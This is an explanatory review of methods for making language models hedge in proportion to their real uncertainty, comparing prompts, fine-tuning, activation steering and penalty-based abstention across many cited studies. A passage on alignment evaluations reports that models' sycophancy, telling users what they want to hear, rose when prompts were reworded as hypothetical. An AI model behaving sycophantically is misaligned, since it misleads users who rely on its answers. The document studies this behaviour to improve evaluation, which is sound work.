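Developers often describe the character they want, as in "You are a careful, humble adviser", and expect the model to behave accordingly. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) suggests that such descriptions may change a model's self-reports more than its behavior. The study measured what share of a prompt's effect appeared in behavior rather than in self-reports. The median share was 0.51 for prompts that gave a directive and 0.15 for prompts that described a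 disposition.

These prompts concerned risk-taking, so the figures may not apply to hedging. Still, developers would probably get better results by specifying the behavior they want. An instruction such as "State the main thing that could make this recommendation wrong" is specific, and a tester can check whether the answer follows it. Examples of suitable answers could help control how much a model hedges, as they did for formality.

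Developers also need to test the description with users who want the opposite, and to compare the model's accuracy, response length and recommendations with and without the description. None of these experiments tested models trained on a written description of their character, and such training could affect behavior differently from a prompt.

### Inferring a trait from one prompt

Evaluators face the reverse problem of inferring what a model is like from its answers. If a model still answers firmly when one prompt asks for caution, they may call it overconfident, even though another wording would have given a different result. Zhan and colleagues recommend testing several wordings with the same meaning and reporting the average, the worst result and the gap between the best and worst.

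In July 2026, a small project did something similar for alignment evaluations, which test models for traits such as dishonesty. It reworded prompts in 26 ways and ran them on 14 models in tests of honesty, persuasion and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Most rewordings had no consistent effect across models and tests, and more capable models weren't clearly less sensitive to them. But in the sycophancy test, rewording the prompt changed almost every model's score more than repeating the original prompt did.

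Presenting the situation as hypothetical increased sycophancy, and this was the most consistent effect. But a hypothetical question arguably differs in meaning from a real one, so the change in wording may not be the only cause. The project also used only two or three original prompts per test and ran each reworded version four times, which is too few to show how sensitive any particular model is to wording.

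The answer options can affect a trait a model appears to have as much as the instruction does. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models moral dilemmas with two opposing options, then added a compromise and an alternative that changed the terms of the conflict. People wrote the added options for some dilemmas, and GPT-5 wrote them for the others.

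| Who chose | Picked an added option written by people | Picked an added option written by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 60.4% | 62.2% |
| Average of 15 models | 41.0% | 82.0% |

An evaluator who saw only the first column might conclude that models are more willing than people to take a side, but the second column suggests the opposite. The two columns cover different dilemmas, so GPT-5's authorship may not explain the difference. But people chose almost the same way in both sets, which makes it less likely that one set called for more compromise.

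Evaluators need to describe a change in a model's behavior as well as score it, even when the change holds across wordings and answer options. *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025) points out that a prompt can make a model more cautious or more attentive to evidence without making it more accurate. For a tentativeness instruction, evaluators would therefore need to report which claims became softer, whether the recommendation changed and what else in the answer changed.

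## Other ways to get the right amount of caution

Besides briefly asking the model for caution, developers can write a more detailed prompt, train the model on well-hedged answers, alter its internal activity while it writes, or let it decline questions when a mistake would be serious. These methods need different kinds of access to the model and affect different parts of the answer.

| Method | What the developer needs | What it targets |
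|---|---|---|
| Detailed prompt about uncertainty | Only the prompt | Wording |
| Fine-tuning on hedged answers | The ability to train the model | Wording |
| Activation steering | Access to the model's internal activity | Wording or reasoning, depending on the direction |
| Stated penalties with an option to defer | One prompt, or several in sequence | Commitment |

### More detailed prompts

Liu and colleagues tested ordinary prompts before testing their own method, *MetaFaith*. They gave 16 models, including GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and several sizes of Llama and Qwen, ten sets of questions with either no instruction about uncertainty or one of four short instructions. They used the faithfulness score on which a model that never hedges gets about 0.5. The models' average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 without an instruction, and from 0.50 to 0.62 with the best prompt for each model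 and question set. The few models that gained 0.2 or more had started well below 0.5. None of the four instructions was best for every model.

The researchers then tried twelve more elaborate strategies on five models, adding each one to a plain request to express uncertainty. This table shows the results for three of the strategies, averaged over three sets of factual questions.

| Prompt | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
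|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| With worked examples | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| With examples that include reasoning | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| With a personality | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.56 |

Giving models a personality, such as shy and bashful, lowered faithfulness for two models, raised it for one and left two unchanged. The scores don't show whether the two models that got worse hedged too little or too much, so they aren't evidence of a reversal.

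*MetaFaith* uses a stronger model, GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to write one of three kinds of system prompt for the model answering the questions. The first has the answering model reflect on its confidence before it words the answer. The second describes it as very good at judging its own certainty, and the third adds examples of hedging language to that description. The researchers tested 20 versions of each kind, so a single lucky wording can't explain the results. They also tested the hedging examples alone. The scores below are for the PopQA questions, with prompts written by GPT-4o.

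| Prompt | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Hedging examples only | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Reflection before answering | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Description of good self-judgment, with hedging examples | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.72 |

The hedging examples alone account for roughly half to four-fifths of the full prompt's gain, so much of the benefit may come from showing models a range of hedges.

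Across all ten question sets, the full prompt raised average faithfulness by up to 0.24 over the plain request and up to 0.30 over no instruction. The largest relative gain was 61%. Human raters preferred its answers to those from the plain request, with a win rate of 83%. Both prompts asked for uncertainty, so the raters were judging how well the models hedged, not just whether they did.

In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) found that even a simple instruction to hedge when uncertain can greatly improve some models' hedging. They measured how often a model's wording, or its refusal to answer, would identify the wrong answer in a pair of one right and one wrong, where chance is 50%. On difficult factual questions, the instruction raised this figure from 62% to 82% for Claude Sonnet 4, but only from 50% to 53% for GPT-5.

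*MetaFaith*'s best score in the table, 0.75, is no higher than uniform moderate hedging would score, so it doesn't show that the hedges tracked the model's uncertainty. The original paper reported that accuracy largely held up under its prompts, but *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by most of the same researchers, states that this kind of prompting lowers accuracy. If so, the prompts change some of the answers as well as their wording.

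Asking a model to reflect doesn't always help. One prompting method, which has the model list facts and reflect on them before stating its confidence, cut GPT-4o-mini's faithfulness on PopQA from 0.57 to 0.21. Firm wording alone can't easily explain a score so far below 0.5, so a measurement problem may account for some of the drop.

### Training on hedged answers

Fine-tuning can make a model hedge without a special prompt. Two papers from autumn 2025 built training examples by sampling several answers from a model, but used those answers differently.

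Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, kept the model's own answers and changed only the hedges. They sampled ten answers to each of 5,654 PopQA questions and scored confidence in each answer by the share of the other nine that were compatible with it. They matched each score to a hedge, using a table based on how people interpret such phrases. Four compatible answers gave a confidence of 4/9, or 0.44, and the hedge "possible", while a confidence of 0.85 gave "very likely". Another model then worked the hedge into the sentence. A version that used less compute added a sentence such as "It is possible." instead. The researchers trained the original model on the hedged answers, including the wrong ones, so that it would learn to word its answers differently without learning new facts.

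| Faithfulness on PopQA | Tülu 3 8B | OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request for uncertainty | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Prompted to express uncertainty | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Trained, hedge worked into the sentence | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Trained, hedge added at the end | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.73 |

Training with the hedge built into the answer clearly beat the prompt on all three models, but training with the hedge added at the end only tied with the prompt on Tülu 3. The gain carried over to two other sets of questions, where OLMo 2 13B scored 0.76 and 0.77 after training, compared with 0.60 and 0.59 when prompted.

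The trained 13B model was at most 3.6 points less accurate than the original model was with an ordinary prompt, but between 1.8 and 6.9 points less accurate than the original was when asked to express uncertainty. Some of that second gap may come from the scoring, which counted an answer as right if the correct name appeared anywhere in it. When the original model was asked to express uncertainty, any answers that mentioned several possibilities had more chances to include the right name.

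A more serious problem is that the method, which is meant to change only the wording of an answer, can also change its apparent meaning. The table of phrases assigns "impossible" to any answer with a confidence of 0.1 or less, and "almost impossible" to those up to 0.2. On PopQA, 54% of the trained 13B model's answers used one of these two phrases. Asked who directed *Two of Us*, the model replied, "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director of Two of Us." This counts as a faithful hedge because most of the model's answers to this question name someone else. But a reader would take the sentence as a denial, and still wouldn't have an answer. Applied to advice, the same method could turn a weakly held "take the start-up job" into "it is unlikely that you should take the start-up job", which sounds like advice to stay. It would often be clearer for the model to say "I don't know".

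Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on sentences written by other models. They sampled ten of Qwen's answers to each of 200 questions and sorted the questions into five levels of certainty by how much the answers differed in meaning. GPT-5, Grok-3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then wrote answers worded to match each level, which gave 8,000 training pairs. In the paper's example prompt, these models received the correct answer and had to express it with different amounts of confidence. A training sentence could therefore pair an answer Qwen had never given with a hedge based on how much Qwen's own answers varied.

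They compared how confident the answers sounded with how accurate they were, rather than with intrinsic confidence. A lower calibration error is better, and so is identifying a higher share of the wrong answers.

| Qwen3-8B | SimpleQA: calibration error | SimpleQA: wrong answer identified | NQ-Open: calibration error | NQ-Open: wrong answer identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 0.78 | 48% | 0.44 | 50% |
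| Told to hedge if uncertain | 0.72 | 66% | 0.41 | 57% |
| After training, ordinary prompt | 0.76 | 58% | 0.28 | 73% |

Training did better than the hedging prompt on NQ-Open but worse on SimpleQA, even though the 200 training questions came from SimpleQA. Both methods improved on the ordinary prompt. The study by Eikema and colleagues therefore provides stronger evidence for training over prompting, though both studies cover only short factual answers from fairly small models.

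The 2026 follow-up to *MetaFaith* separates judging confidence from putting it into words. The model first learns to give each sentence a number that matches its intrinsic confidence. Among the answers that do this well, training gives more weight to those where the model also correctly predicted how closely its numbers would match. A second model then rewrites the text with suitable hedges. Human raters preferred the result to the strongest alternative in 96% of comparisons on average, for qualities such as naturalness and helpfulness. A developer can change the style of hedging without retraining the model. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* uses a similar rewriting step and instructs the rewriter to preserve the original meaning. If the rewriter complies, the new wording doesn't change which option the model recommends.

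### Adding doubt inside the model

Ji and colleagues made answers more tentative by adding a hedging direction to a model's internal activity. In *VERS*, Vitenko (November 2026) shows that a direction meant to add doubt doesn't always do so. Vitenko used two models trained to translate between activity and text. One describes the activity at a given moment in words, including a prediction of what comes next, and the other turns a description back into activity. Vitenko edited the description and compared the activity before and after the edit to get a direction to add.

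Vitenko chose 35 points in one maths solution by Qwen3-1.7B, each just before the model expressed doubt about its work. One edit replaced the prediction with a sentence that continued the calculation, and the other replaced it with "Wait, let me double-check that." Averaging the changes from each edit gave one direction for removing doubt and another for adding it.

Steering with the doubt-removing direction cut about 90% of the doubting paragraphs on easy questions. Vitenko then tried to increase doubt on 400 questions, either by using the doubt-adding direction or by reversing the doubt-removing one. Without steering, the model wrote about 27 to 29 doubting paragraphs per answer.

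| Strength of steering | Change with the doubt-adding direction | Change with the doubt-removing direction reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | +0.2 | +24.5 |
| 0.5 | +1.3 | +50.9 |
| 1.0 | −1.1 | +194.6 |

None of the changes in the middle column differs reliably from zero. But applying the doubt edit once, at a point where the model was about to continue normally, raised the chance of doubt in the next paragraph from 8.8% to 35.1%. Vitenko suggests that the 35 original points were a poor choice for this edit because the model was already about to express doubt there. The two directions were also almost unrelated mathematically, so a developer can't assume that adding doubt is the opposite of removing it.

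Increasing doubt didn't make the model more accurate. At the lowest strength, the reversed direction nearly doubled the number of paragraphs expressing doubt, with no clear change in accuracy. At the highest strength, 55% of answers reached the length limit and accuracy fell by five points. The study counted words such as "Wait" in the model's reasoning, so it doesn't show whether the final answers became less committed.

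Steering, like prompting, can also make a model express unwarranted doubt. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) gives the example of the question of when the current Dalai Lama was born. The model normally treats this question as clear. After the researchers added a direction for ambiguity, it called the question slightly ambiguous because several people have held the title, even though the word "current" specifies which one.

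Steering a model can also have side effects. Adarsh, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Steering Shifts Discourse*, steered three open models toward or away from eleven behaviors, such as seeking wealth or preferring immediate rewards. A judge model compared the steered and unsteered answers on 15 qualities of the text. Of 495 statistical tests, 86% showed a significant change. Ambiguity increased in 94% of the tests for that quality, and contradiction increased in 91%. Support from evidence fell in 49% and rose in 33%.

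Doubt was not among the eleven behaviors, so the exact figures may not apply to it. But greater ambiguity is an especially awkward side effect when the goal is to add caution, because a vague answer can look tentative. A judge that scores only the overall level of hedging might count the added ambiguity as the intended caution.

The researchers could often undo a side effect by adding a second direction, which restored the affected quality to its original level in 78% of the cases they tried and kept the intended behavior in about 93%. They corrected one quality at a time, chose answers where steering had changed that quality from one extreme to the other, and increased the correction until it worked. The six qualities they tried to restore didn't include ambiguity or contradiction. Of the 484 corrected answers they read, 26% had visible defects, most often repetition.

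### Making mistakes costly

A developer can change when the model commits to an answer without changing the wording. To do this, the developer must state the penalty for a wrong answer and allow the model to decline, which earns nothing, as with the reward in *Honesty over Accuracy*. If a right answer gains 1 point and a wrong one loses 8, the model should answer only when it is more than 89% sure. If a right answer gains 8 points and a wrong one loses 1, it need only be more than 11% sure, so even a random guess among four options is worthwhile.

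*Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) tested whether six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, follow this logic on multiple-choice questions from medical exams (MedQA), general subjects (MMLU) and graduate-level science (GPQA). In the most extreme test, a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so refusing was always best. The models refused only 6% to 42% of the time on the science questions, but 93% to 99% of the time when the researchers turned the problem into a simple gamble with no question to answer. They could apply the rule by itself, but mostly failed to combine it with answering a question and judging their own confidence.

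The researchers therefore split the task into three steps: answer the question, estimate the chance that the answer is right, and decide whether to give it. They tried this as one prompt listing the steps and as three separate prompts. Each method had three wordings, and the table averages the scores over wordings and models. A model scores 1 for getting everything right and 0 for refusing everything.

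| Method | MedQA, gain 1, loss 8 | MMLU, gain 1, loss 8 | GPQA, gain 1, loss 8 | GPQA, gain 8, loss 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not told the stakes | −0.62 | −0.41 | −3.66 | 0.41 |
| Told the stakes | −0.57 | −0.36 | −3.47 | 0.40 |
| Steps in one prompt | −0.60 | −0.39 | −3.43 | 0.39 |
| Steps in separate prompts | −0.16 | 0.01 | −1.31 | 0.36 |

Neither telling the models the stakes nor listing the steps in one prompt helped much. Giving each step its own prompt helped much more when wrong answers carried large penalties, partly because the models then worked out expected values far more often. On two of the three question sets, though, this method still scored worse than refusing every question, and on the third it scored only slightly better. When penalties were small, it lowered scores because the models declined questions they should have guessed on. Two reasoning models, o3-mini and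 DeepSeek-R1, also did better with separate prompts on the high-stakes GPQA tests, though their scores remained below zero.

A later study, *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), found a similar problem. As the penalty for a mistake rose, the models' stated confidence stayed about the same, which is reasonable because a penalty doesn't change the chance of being right. But the models didn't decline to answer often enough to offset the higher penalty, and their scores fell well below zero on hard questions.

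Even a large rise in refusals doesn't show that a model is adjusting its caution to the stakes. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) told twelve versions of small open models to answer only if their chance of being right exceeded a stated threshold. At a 75% threshold, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised refusals from 20% to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the refusal rate by less than one percentage point.

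Larger models may make more use of the threshold. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model used both its confidence and the threshold, but weighted its confidence about 1.5 times as heavily as it should have.

A developer can avoid this problem by having ordinary software compare the model's confidence with the threshold. Raising the threshold then never leads to more answers. But the software still needs a good estimate of confidence. When Moon adjusted the estimates using one set of questions and applied the same adjustment to another, the method did worse than the "I abstain" line at a threshold of 75%.

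All these tests used questions with known answers. Nobody can easily score advice on whether a woman should leave her job, so a developer of an advice product would need a different rule for deferring, such as "If you don't know the user's savings, ask before recommending a pay cut."

### Testing a caution prompt

A developer can find out whether a particular prompt works with a fairly small experiment:

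1. Collect questions like those users will ask. Include some that the model answers consistently and some that it doesn't, since a good caution prompt should affect the two groups differently.
2. Write at least three versions of the prompt that mean the same thing, and one that asks for much more caution. Keep a control with no instruction. If the stronger version has the same effect as the others, the model may be reacting to the presence of a caution prompt and ignoring how much caution it asks for.
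3. Run the control and every version about 20 times on each question, in a new conversation each time. Estimate intrinsic confidence separately for each version, because a prompt can change what the model answers as well as how it words it.
4. Record the choice in each answer: which option the model recommends, or whether it refuses, asks a question or makes no choice. Check accuracy too when the right answer is known.
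5. Score how decisive each claim sounds, without telling the judge which prompt produced it. Have people score a sample as a check.
6. Calculate faithfulness, and check that decisiveness rises and falls with confidence, since uniform hedging can also raise the score.
7. Look at each wording's results before averaging them. If only one of the three works, a small edit to the prompt could undo the improvement.
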